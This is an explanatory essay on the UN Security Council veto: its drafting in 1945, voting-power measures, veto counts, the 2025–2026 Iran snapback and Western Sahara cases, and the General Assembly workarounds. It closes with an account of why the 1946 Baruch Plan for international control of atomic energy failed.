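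The great powers soon turned out to disagree about what they had accepted at Yalta. When New Zealand asked which decisions the veto covered, only Britain replied. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable to the Australian government, reports that the British delegate thought the veto did not apply to investigating a dispute. The Soviet Union wanted the veto to cover even the decision to discuss one. The Soviets gave way on discussion in June, and the four sponsoring governments then issued a joint statement that put investigation under the veto after all. They argued that an investigation could begin a "chain of events" leading to enforcement, and that the Council might not be able to turn back once it had started.

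Australia proposed an amendment to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. Two days before the vote, Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, predicted that it would fail because it needed a two-thirds majority and "under great pressure most countries will yield". Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. He ripped up a copy of the draft to make his point. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with fifteen delegations abstaining and five absent. Evatt reported that some of the abstainers had earlier declared their support. Several Latin American governments later denied that pressure had swayed them.

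Evatt also tried to loosen the rules on amending the Charter, which he regarded as a temporary document for the first years of peace. He proposed letting two successive Assemblies pass an amendment by a two-thirds vote if three of the five permanent members agreed. The Soviet Union wanted a fixed Charter, and the American delegation did not believe Congress would ratify a treaty that other countries might later rewrite.

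James argues that none of this was inevitable, and that the number of vetoes, their holders and their scope were undecided until the last days of the conference. He is persuasive about scope, since even the British delegate had expected investigations to be exempt from the veto. A Charter with no veto at all seems less plausible, because both the United States and the Soviet Union insisted on one for enforcement, and Evatt, their most stubborn critic, conceded it.

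### How much difference the veto makes

One way to measure the veto is to count the combinations of members that can pass a resolution. If each of the fifteen members either votes yes or does not, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With the veto, the yes votes must include all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. There are 1,024 possible groups of elected members, and 176 of them have three members or fewer (1 + 10 + 45 + 120), so 848 combinations can pass a resolution. Without the veto, any nine members would be enough.

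| Rule | Combinations that pass | Share of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen must agree, as under the League | 1 | 0.003% |
| Nine votes, including all five permanent members | 848 | 2.6% |
| Any nine votes | 9,949 | 30.4% |

The veto removes about two-thirds of the voting patterns that would pass under a plain nine-vote rule. Each of the 15 members can vote yes, vote no or abstain, which gives 3¹⁵ possible patterns, or about 14.3 million. Of these, 442,347 would pass under a plain nine-vote rule and 146,796 pass under the Council's actual rule. Counting only yes and no votes puts the share removed at about 91 per cent, but this overstates the veto's effect because it treats a permanent member's abstention as a no. If abstentions by permanent members blocked resolutions, only 26,025 patterns would pass, so the practice of not counting them as vetoes, which began with the Soviet abstention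 in 1946, has made it much easier for the Council to pass resolutions.

Another measure is the Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954. Imagine that the fifteen members join the yes side one at a time in random order. One of them will turn a losing group into a winning one, and a member's index is its chance of being that one. An elected member is decisive only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three elected ones. Its chance of arriving ninth is 1/15. The eight members ahead of it could be any of 3,003 groups, and 84 of those contain all five permanent members. Its index is therefore

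(1/15) × (84/3,003) ≈ 0.0019.

The ten elected members together have about 0.019 of the total voting power. The permanent members have the other 0.981, or about 0.196 each, so a permanent member has roughly 105 times the voting power of an elected one.

The index depends only on the voting rules. It treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, although some governments nearly always vote together and others rarely do. Britain and France get the same score as Russia, although neither has cast a veto since 1989. Elected members also have more influence as a group than their tiny scores suggest, because any seven of them can defeat a resolution by withholding their votes. The index also doesn't measure what a state can do if it loses the vote.

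### The arguments for and against

Connally defended the veto again in the General Assembly in 1946. According to an account of the debate in the National Library of New Zealand, he argued that a Council decision taken against a permanent member's determined opposition "would mean war, not peace". If nine members could order sanctions or force against a nuclear-armed state, other states would have to confront that state or damage the Council's credibility by ignoring its order.

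The veto may also keep the great powers in the UN. The Charter's sponsors said that permanent members could not be expected to act on decisions they had opposed in serious matters of war and peace. All five have remained in the UN for more than eighty years, a much better record than the League's. Japan's exit from the League in 1933 shows that a great power may leave after losing a vote. The UN's record doesn't prove that the veto kept the five in, since membership has other benefits.

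These arguments justify a veto over force and sanctions, which is all that Evatt was willing to accept. They do much less to justify letting one state block an inquiry or a candidate for Secretary-General. The sponsors' "chain of events" argument was meant to justify this broader veto, but a permanent member that allowed an investigation could still veto enforcement later.

Evatt thought the veto's worst defect was that a single state could stop the Council from helping two sides settle a dispute early, before either used force. Permanent members can use the veto to protect their friends as well as themselves. The legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, whom James quotes, attributes much of the Council's failure to respond to mass atrocities to vetoes or threats of them. The Charter's list of permanent members also still reflects the great powers of 1945, and any state on the list can block a change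 to it. Abolishing the veto would mainly make it easier for the Council to hold inquiries, make appointments and act against weaker states that a permanent member protects. The Council would still lack the means to coerce a great power.

A veto can keep the Council from approving an action, but a powerful state can still act without approval. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) models how this affects bargaining. As an invented example, suppose the scale of a military intervention runs from 0 (none) to 10. A superpower wants 8, and a permanent member with a veto wants 2. If a veto would mean no intervention, that member will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from its preference as 0 is. But if the superpower can credibly threaten to intervene at 7 with its allies, the other member will accept anything below 7, because a veto would lead to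 an intervention at 7. The superpower may settle for 6 to share the costs and gain the Council's approval. If the two sides misjudge each other, they may fail to agree even though both would have preferred a deal. The five permanent members' vetoes are legally equal, but a veto gives its holder less bargaining power against a state that can act without the Council.

A state that can act without the Council may still want its approval. In *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005), Voeten argues that approval reassures other governments and their citizens about the political consequences of a war. He doubts that this influence comes from legal consistency or fair procedures, and describes the Council as a pact among elites that helps states agree on limits to a superpower's use of force. On this account, the veto helps make approval valuable,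 because governments that might have resisted the war had the chance to block approval and chose not to. Early in 2003, the United States and Britain spent weeks seeking a further resolution on Iraq, although both maintained that they did not legally need one. When they could not get it, they abandoned the effort and invaded.

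## What has the veto stopped, and how far can other states work around it?

By the end of November 2026, the five permanent members had cast 323 vetoes. SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally on a website about Council practice, reached 320 in April, and Russia and China have since cast three more.

| Permanent member | 1946–1989 | 1990–November 2026 | Total |
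|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 114 | 44 | 158 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| All five | 232 | 91 | 323 |

The tally leaves out two vetoes over the choice of Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996, because the Council voted in private and did not record which countries were responsible. If three permanent members opposed the same draft, it counts as three vetoes. In all, permanent members have blocked 267 proposals, including the two on the choice of Secretary-General.

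The Soviet Union used 51 of its vetoes to keep new members out of the UN, mostly in the early years, when the General Assembly leaned towards the West. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970. The UN Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list shows that all but three of the American vetoes since 1990 concerned Israel and the Palestinians. China has not vetoed anything alone since 1999.

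Vetoes became rarer after the Cold War and then more common again. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the New York research organisation Security Council Report, permanent members blocked 30 proposals in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the next ten. The seven vetoes in 2024 were the most in any year since 1986.

### What the count misses

A permanent member can often block a draft without a vote by letting the other members know that it would veto the text. The sponsors then drop the draft or weaken it until it can pass. Diplomats call this a pocket veto. It is hard to document because governments seldom circulate a draft officially unless they expect the Council to adopt it. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where the threat of a veto prevented a serious response to atrocities. In 1999 NATO went to war over Kosovo without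 the Council's authorisation because its members expected Russia, and possibly China, to veto it.

Permanent members can also hold up routine business. In 2026 a dispute about sanctions on Iran kept the Council from naming the heads of its sanctions committees and other subsidiary bodies for eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). Elected members normally fill these posts, but all five permanent members must agree to the assignments.

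A government that can count on a permanent member's protection has less reason to compromise, even before anyone drafts a resolution. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists US vetoes of drafts on Gaza in June and September 2025, both cast against the other fourteen members. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them with China.

But some vetoes stopped very little. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft on aid deliveries into Syria, and the Council agreed soon afterwards to let the deliveries continue. Russia told the General Assembly that month that vetoes were often "the consequence of a tactical struggle in the Council", in which one side wanted to make the other look bad. That claim is self-serving, but sponsors do sometimes put a draft to a vote when they expect it to be vetoed. Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed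 ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981, but the Council still imposed a binding arms embargo on South Africa in 1977.

The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the veto matters. Two cases from 2026 are more useful, because the drafts show what would have happened without a veto.

### Iran and the reversed veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the UN's sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution that did so. The negotiators solved this with an arrangement that diplomats call snapback. Under Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted to support the deal, a party could complain that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If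 it did not, the old sanctions returned.

The usual veto applied to that resolution, so Britain, France or the United States could each restore the sanctions alone by voting no. A Russian or Chinese veto would also have restored them, so neither country could use its veto to help Iran.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the process on 28 August 2025. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian draft to postpone the deadline failed by the same count a week later, according to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025). Both drafts were five votes short of passing, so they would have failed even if no member had a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad,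 ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

Russia and China accepted this procedure in 2015 but reject its result. Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, three weeks after the sanctions returned, and that the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue ended with it. France replies that the earlier sanctions resolution was already back in force by then, as the UN Secretary-General acknowledged. China's representative blamed the United States for leaving the nuclear agreement and later striking Iran during negotiations, according to UN News' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

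Snapback also restored the authority for a panel of experts to report on violations. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel's mandate ran only until 26 September 2026, and extending it required an ordinary resolution. The United States proposed another year, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal on 17 September, which ended the panel. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Lederer, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). The American delegation accused Russia and China of trying "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities" (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The delegation said it would now concentrate on getting the Iran sanctions committee a chair and updating the list of targets.

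Snapback worked as intended, and Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning. But it removed the veto only from that decision. The two countries could still use an ordinary veto to end the monitoring, and they could hold up the committee. They can also deal with Iran as though the sanctions did not exist, which in practice has the effect of a veto. Britain and others insist that the sanctions bind every UN member, but they have no easy way to make Russia or China apply them.

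### How a mission ended without anyone voting to end it

Western Sahara is a desert territory on the Atlantic coast of Africa that Spain ruled until the 1970s. Morocco now holds nearly all of it, and the Polisario Front, an indigenous Sahrawi movement that Algeria supports, wants independence. After a ceasefire in 1991, the UN sent a mission to monitor the truce and organise a referendum, which never took place because the two sides could not agree on who should vote. Morocco wanted to include Sahrawis living in the area it controlled, and Polisario wanted to use the old Spanish census.

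The Council kept extending the mission anyway. In October 2025 it renewed the mandate for a year, this time with Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for talks. Eleven members voted in favour and none against (United Nations, 2025). Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not take part.

A year later the United States proposed a text that went further. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the draft called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the "only feasible solution". It would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission that had no referendum to prepare. On 30 October 2026 eleven members voted for it and Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the existing mandate for a year. Three members voted in favour, the United States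 voted against, and eleven abstained. The American vote does not count as a veto because the draft was six votes short of passing.

The mandate ran out the next day, and the mission began to shut down on 1 November. It had an authorised strength of 534 and a yearly budget of just over $62 million, according to ABC News' *UN’s peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). Morocco welcomed the closure. Polisario, which had thanked Russia for its veto, called the end of the mission unacceptable. Polisario had pulled out of the ceasefire in 2020, and low-level fighting has continued since.

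The Russian veto stopped the Council from endorsing Moroccan sovereignty. It was only part of the reason the peacekeepers left, though headlines blamed it. If Russia had abstained, as it did in 2025, they would still have left six months later. The mission could have continued if six more members had supported the Russian draft and the United States had not vetoed it.

The mission's history partly supports the view that international bodies work only where the great powers agree. It lasted while they tolerated it and closed within two days of their falling out. But it failed to hold a referendum in all the years when no great power was blocking it, because the local parties disagreed.

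In both 2026 cases, a lot depended on what would happen if the Council adopted nothing:

| Measure | If the Council adopts nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from the Iran sanctions | Sanctions return | Returned on 27 September 2025 |
| Restored Iran sanctions | Sanctions continue | Still in force, though Russia and China deny it |
| Iran expert panel | Mandate lapses | Ended in September 2026 |
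| Western Sahara mission | Mandate lapses | Ended on 31 October 2026 |

A veto preserves whatever happens if the Council doesn't act. Because the Western Sahara mission had a yearly mandate, any permanent member could close it by vetoing renewal, whereas any of them could have kept it open if it had run until the Council voted to close it. Russia had already vetoed renewals to end the work of chemical-weapons investigators in Syria in 2017 and of the panel on North Korean sanctions in 2024. Governments have good reasons to want expiry dates, since a single permanent member could otherwise keep a useless or harmful mission going for decades. But a body that needs the Council's approval every year has little independence from the permanent members.

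### What the General Assembly can do instead

The best-known way around a deadlocked Council is the Uniting for Peace resolution, which the General Assembly passed in November 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the Assembly take over when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Either nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call an emergency session, and no one can veto the Council's referral because it is procedural. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including armed force, by a two-thirds vote.

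The Council has made eight such referrals, and the Assembly has used the procedure on its own initiative five times. The Assembly has recommended force only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN operation in Korea. Lawyers still disagree about whether that request added anything to what the Council had already approved.

The procedure's greatest success came in 1956. On 30 October Britain and France vetoed two drafts on Israel's invasion of Egypt, which they were about to join. The Assembly took up the matter and created the UN's first peacekeeping force. Wang (2025) points out in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today’s Challenges* that the force relied on consent and neutrality, unlike the armed enforcement the Charter's drafters intended. Britain and France withdrew their troops before the end of the year. Two permanent members gave up something they wanted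 after a body without binding powers told them to. But the United States was also putting severe financial pressure on Britain, and the Soviet Union opposed the invasion. The Assembly probably made it easier for Britain and France to leave, but they probably would not have left because of the Assembly alone.

No stronger ally has put comparable pressure on Russia over Ukraine. The Security Council referred the invasion to the General Assembly in February 2022, its first referral since 1982. The Assembly deplored the invasion and has since demanded the return of Ukrainian children whom Russia had taken, but it could not make Russia comply. In November 2022 it also recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, set up six months later. The register can record claims against Russia without Russia's cooperation, but recording a claim does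 not make Russia pay it.

The Assembly can also act without this procedure. It now meets all year and regularly takes up subjects that are before the Council. In 2004 the International Court of Justice took the view that only coercive action is reserved for the Council. After repeated vetoes over Syria, the Assembly created a body in December 2016 to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes there, and another in 2023 to trace missing people, neither of which needed the Council's approval. The evidence body could gather testimony and documents for prosecutors, but it had no power to arrest anyone or make the Syrian government open a prison.

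In *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston (2026) argues that the Assembly should likewise use its own authority to continue some of the monitoring in Western Sahara. This seems legally possible but harder in practice, because peacekeepers normally work with the consent of whoever controls the territory, and Morocco wanted the mission gone. An Assembly mission could watch the strip of land Morocco does not hold, or collect reports from outside, but it would probably not get the access the old mission had.

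### Making permanent members explain themselves

Since April 2022 every veto has led to a debate. Under Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein proposed, the General Assembly must meet within ten working days of a veto unless an emergency session is already dealing with the subject. The state that cast the veto may choose to speak first, and every one had done so up to the end of 2025.

Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored the resolution and gave up little by doing so. Britain and France no longer used the veto, and the Assembly was already regularly debating Israel and the Palestinians in an emergency session. All three also wanted to draw attention to Russia, which had just vetoed a draft resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine.

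Moutawakil (2026), in *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU se penche sur le veto russe*, counts fifteen of these debates since 2022. They do not reopen the Council's decision, and the Assembly need not adopt anything. Supporters hope that having to defend a veto in public will make governments less willing to cast one. The library's list gives little sign of this. Permanent members vetoed nine draft resolutions in the four years before April 2022 and eighteen in the four years after. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza explain much of the rise, and there might have been more vetoes without the debates. Still, Security Council Report, which likes the idea of the debates, concludes that they have not curbed the veto.

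### Acting outside the UN

A group of governments can do some of the Council's work itself. When Russia ended the panel on North Korea, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own team to report on violations. Such a group can share intelligence, pay investigators and make its members' companies and banks comply with sanctions, and permanent members outside the group have no vote on what it does.

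A coalition also has no authority over anyone outside it. A UN panel can ask any UN member for information and remind it of its legal duty to apply the sanctions. Eleven like-minded governments can only publish what they find, and the accused can dismiss it as hostile propaganda. Coalitions therefore work best when their members control something the target needs, such as markets or technology, and worst when the target can get it from a permanent member that has stayed outside.

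A coalition that wants to use force is in a much weaker legal position. The Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Council's authorisation, and NATO's war over Kosovo met neither condition. NATO could still fight because Yugoslavia was not a great power and Russia was not willing to defend it.

### Proposals to limit the veto

The Kosovo war also led French officials to think about restraint in using the veto. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members voluntarily suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have supported the idea. That same year, a group of smaller states drew up a separate code of conduct that asks every Council member not to vote against "credible" draft resolutions to prevent or stop such crimes. Britain insisted on the word "credible" before it would sign. The code has the support of 130 member states.

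No other permanent member has joined the French proposal, and only two of the five, Britain and France, support the code. Both had already stopped using the veto before they promised restraint. China, Russia and the United States reportedly kept similar language out of the 2005 UN summit declaration.

Other reformers want to enforce the Charter's existing rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Council members followed the rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found sixteen breaches from 1952 to 1990. When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no other permanent member objected on this ground, possibly because they did not want the rule applied to themselves. The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on what counts as a dispute. A clear answer would make it harder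 for a permanent member to block peace proposals in its own wars, but it would not affect vetoes that protect an ally.

Wang, who heads a think tank in Beijing, makes a more drastic proposal to expand the Council to the 21 members of the G20, all with permanent seats, though only the present five would have vetoes. Fifteen of the 21 and two-thirds of the General Assembly could together override a single veto, but two vetoes would still block a draft.

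Judging by the voting record, the United States would lose most from allowing overrides of lone vetoes. Since 1990 it has cast all 27 of its vetoes alone, while Russia has cast 26 of its 44 alone and China only two of its 20. The American vetoes on Gaza would have been open to an override, as would Russia's on Western Sahara, but the joint veto of the Iran panel would have stood. Permanent members would adapt, for instance by trading votes so that none had to veto alone. That would be easier for Russia and China, which already vote together often, than for the United States, whose usual partners no longer cast vetoes.

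A new voting rule would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Security Council Report considers an amendment unlikely in the near or medium term. The General Assembly has been negotiating over the Council's structure since 2009 without agreeing even on who should get new seats. Wang's plan would also need the US Senate to consent to a rule aimed at how the United States votes.

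## Why did the 1946 plan for world control of atomic energy fail?

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. Governments have probably never come closer to putting a dangerous technology under a body with real power over the strongest states.

The talks grew out of a trade made in Moscow in December 1945, described in *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress. The Americans wanted a UN commission that would proceed by stages, so that they would not have to disclose weapons secrets before safeguards existed. The Soviet Union agreed, and in return the commission would answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 without a dissenting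 vote. Its members were the eleven states then on the Council, plus Canada. They spent much of the next three years arguing about stages and the veto.

### Ownership instead of inspection

The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare a policy. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency in Tennessee. The best known was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants set out their proposal in March 1946 in the Acheson-Lilienthal report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

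The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, which was to let each country develop atomic energy, forbid it to make bombs, and send inspectors to check. (The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, works roughly this way.) One reason was that most of the steps that lead to a power station also lead to a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. Checking every mine and factory would also take a great many inspectors. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such police work, and expected so many foreign inspectors to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

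Under the 1946 plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, the plants that separate uranium for bombs, and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could still run research reactors and power stations under licence. A government that ran its own uranium mine would be breaking the treaty whatever it wanted the uranium for, so nobody would need to guess at its intentions. The Authority would also do its own research so that its staff would recognise new dangers.

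The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the system broke down. A government could still send soldiers to seize the plants on its territory, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls this "a clear signal of warlike intent". The consultants estimated that the government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, so other countries would have months of warning.

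The scheme was weaker against a secret programme. The consultants argued that nobody could hide an effort that ran from the mine to the bomb, yet the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. That surprise suggests the consultants were too confident, although it was not a fair test of the scheme, since no international staff were working in Soviet mines.

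The consultants also relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing nuclear fuel with other isotopes so that it would work in a power station but not readily in a bomb. Doubts arose almost at once. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, announced that leading bomb scientists had met to review how much safety denaturing offered. Denaturing never became the safeguard the consultants had hoped for, so the power stations they wanted to leave in national hands were more dangerous than they had assumed.

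### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. After mining companies objected to international ownership, he proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over uranium, a vaguer term that let national and private operators keep their mines. His most important change was to add punishment for violations.

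The consultants had left punishment out of their plan. They considered it a political question and expected a serious violation to lead to war anyway. Acheson described the plan as a warning device. Baruch thought a warning of three months to a year was not enough. On 14 June 1946 he told the Commission that violators must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no permanent member should be able to veto it. The offences included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants, and running a dangerous project without a licence.

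The United States had insisted on a veto over enforcement a year earlier, and Baruch's clause would have removed it in atomic matters. The risk to the United States was small, because most of the Council's members were friendly. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups still unanimously opposed punishments because they did not think they would work. Baruch also consulted the military chiefs. Eisenhower and Nimitz had doubts, while Spaatz, who commanded the air forces, was in favour.

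### The Soviet proposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet proposal five days after Baruch's speech. It began with a ban on atomic weapons and left most of the system for checking compliance to be worked out later.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them, with looser control of mines | Governments keep them |
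| Inspection | Limited, because the Authority runs the plants | Free access for the Authority's staff | A committee would study methods |
| American bombs | Given up at an unspecified stage | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | Not covered | Penalties for listed offences | National laws, with a committee to study sanctions |
| Security Council veto | Not covered | Does not protect violators | Applies in full |

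On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No member could veto the Commission's reports, and in September 1947 the Commission approved the next one even though the Soviet Union voted against it. But the Soviet Union could still stop the plan by refusing to sign a treaty or to let the Authority on to its territory, because the plan could not work without both.

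The Soviet Union cast a formal veto only in the summer of 1948, against a Security Council resolution approving the UN Atomic Energy Commission's reports. By then the Commission had declared itself deadlocked. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the vote did not end the deadlock. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

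### Did the veto clause matter?

Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann, and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all argued that Baruch's clause would make no difference if a great power broke the treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) agree in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

If the Soviet Union had joined and then seized the Authority's plants on Soviet territory, Baruch's clause would have let the Council vote for war over Soviet objections. But the Council had no army of its own, so its members would have had to fight the Soviet Union themselves. Members willing to do that could have gone to war without the Council's vote, and the vote would hardly have persuaded the others.

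The critics were right about the military position, but they overlooked the law. The UN Charter allows force without the Council's approval only in self-defence against an armed attack, and a government that seizes a reactor has not yet attacked anyone. American negotiators noticed this gap and suggested in one memorandum that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some steps towards an atomic attack. Other countries could then have responded lawfully despite a Soviet veto, which would have given Baruch much of what he wanted without changing the Council's voting rule.

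The critics' argument also works less well for smaller countries. If a Soviet ally had seized a plant, other states could have punished it without fighting a great power, but a Soviet veto could have stopped the Council from ordering them to do so. Short of war, the Council could also have ordered trade sanctions, but only if no one vetoed them. Baruch's clause would therefore have had some value.

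The clause would have let a Council full of American allies lawfully order a war against the Soviet Union. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department and whom Wu cites, thought it let the Soviets reject the plan by defending the great powers' rights under the Charter instead of having to explain their position on inspection. Baruch had also told Americans so often that the clause was essential that he could not easily drop it.

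The Soviet Union showed one sign of flexibility in 1947, when it proposed that the control body could take decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Nobody tried to find out which cases it meant. Wu presents this as Baruch's missed opportunity, but Baruch had already resigned after the December 1946 vote, so his successors deserve at least part of the blame. Pursuing the offer might have settled how the Authority would run its daily business, but not who would own the plants or who could search for hidden ones.

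The United States itself might not have accepted Baruch's proposal to end the great powers' veto over enforcement. Baruch cleared the proposal with Truman and briefed senators, who seemed to welcome it, but the Senate never had to vote on a treaty containing it. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers would vigorously oppose giving up this veto.

### Who would give up what first?

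The American plan would have begun with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the survey as one of Baruch's changes, although Wu shows that the consultants had already made it a necessary first step. The United States would give up its bombs last, at a stage nobody defined, and could keep making them until then. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then abandoned the process, losing little.

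Wallace made the same complaint to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. But Truman wrote to Baruch that month that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm.

The order of steps the Soviets proposed was just as one-sided. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. If the United States had destroyed its bombs within three months, it would have lost its main military advantage before any inspector had looked for a Soviet bomb programme. The Soviets admitted that nothing guaranteed a treaty on controls would follow the one banning the weapons.

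Better drafting could not easily have solved this, because whichever country moved first would have been exposed until the other followed. The two sides also could not tell how much they were trading. The United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, but it kept the number so secret that its own planners had drawn up a war plan that January requiring 196. Opening the stockpile to inspectors as a gesture of good faith would have shown the Soviet Union how weak the American monopoly was. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between inspection and security therefore affected the Americans too.

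It is hard to say how sincere the American offer was. Zaidi and Dafoe find strong signs that the consultants believed in their plan, and Truman was interested enough early in the year to let it go forward. But by the middle of 1946 his administration had lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. So were the Soviets, who also wanted to learn what they could about the American programme. In July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Some historians have suggested that Baruch designed his plan to be refused. Yet he had also wanted to extend the talks to all weapons, until Byrnes stopped him, which would be odd if he wanted only a quick refusal. The lack of sincerity on both sides helps explain why neither looked hard for a compromise, though it does not show that one existed.

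### Inspectors, and Stalin's bomb

Even if the American offer was sincere, inspectors would have had to enter one of the most closed countries in the world. Between 1946 and 1954 the Soviet Union admitted hardly any foreigners except diplomats and Communists. The Commission's majority wanted inspectors to travel without hindrance from national or local officials. Gromyko replied that inspection was incompatible with sovereignty. Later Soviet proposals allowed periodic visits to plants that a government had declared, but included almost no provisions for finding undeclared ones.

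The consultants had hoped that international ownership would make inspection less intrusive. For the Soviet Union, ownership was worse than inspection, because foreigners would have permanently run mines and factories on Soviet soil. Gromyko called the idea "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

He spoke mostly of sovereignty, but his government also had military reasons to object. A survey of its mines and plants would have revealed targets for American bombers, and foreign visitors would have seen how badly the war had damaged the country. The fear of attack had some basis. In the late 1940s several American generals and newspaper columnists argued for a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States at least to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten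 the Soviet state's survival.

Stalin also wanted his own bomb. According to historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, he committed himself fully to building one after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Gromyko said much the same some forty years later. But he also said Stalin expected Truman to keep the American bombs, so we can't infer from his recollection what Stalin would have done if he had believed the United States would give them up. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

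Both governments thought they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had estimated three or four years, which was about right, but Truman believed Groves. Few people could challenge Groves because he controlled the secret information needed for any estimate. The Americans therefore saw little need to improve their offer, and Stalin had little reason to accept a poor one if he expected to have a bomb soon. In Fearon's account of bargaining, talks stall in this way when both sides can tolerate delay.

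Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that clearer American policymaking would probably not have prevented it. The evidence supports them, since neither dropping the veto clause nor handing over the bombs earlier would have resolved the Soviet objections to ownership and inspection. The two sides argued publicly about the veto clause, but it was probably the least important of the main obstacles.

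Zaidi and Dafoe also consider what might have changed the result. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and been succeeded by more accommodating leaders, or the United States and the Soviet Union might have been equally strong and found it easier to agree on equal sacrifices. They do not list a different voting rule in the Security Council.

### What can one failure teach?

Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine main lessons from the episode, but warn that it is a single case. One large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise readers to learn more from how people behaved than from the result. Some of the lessons need more evidence than others.

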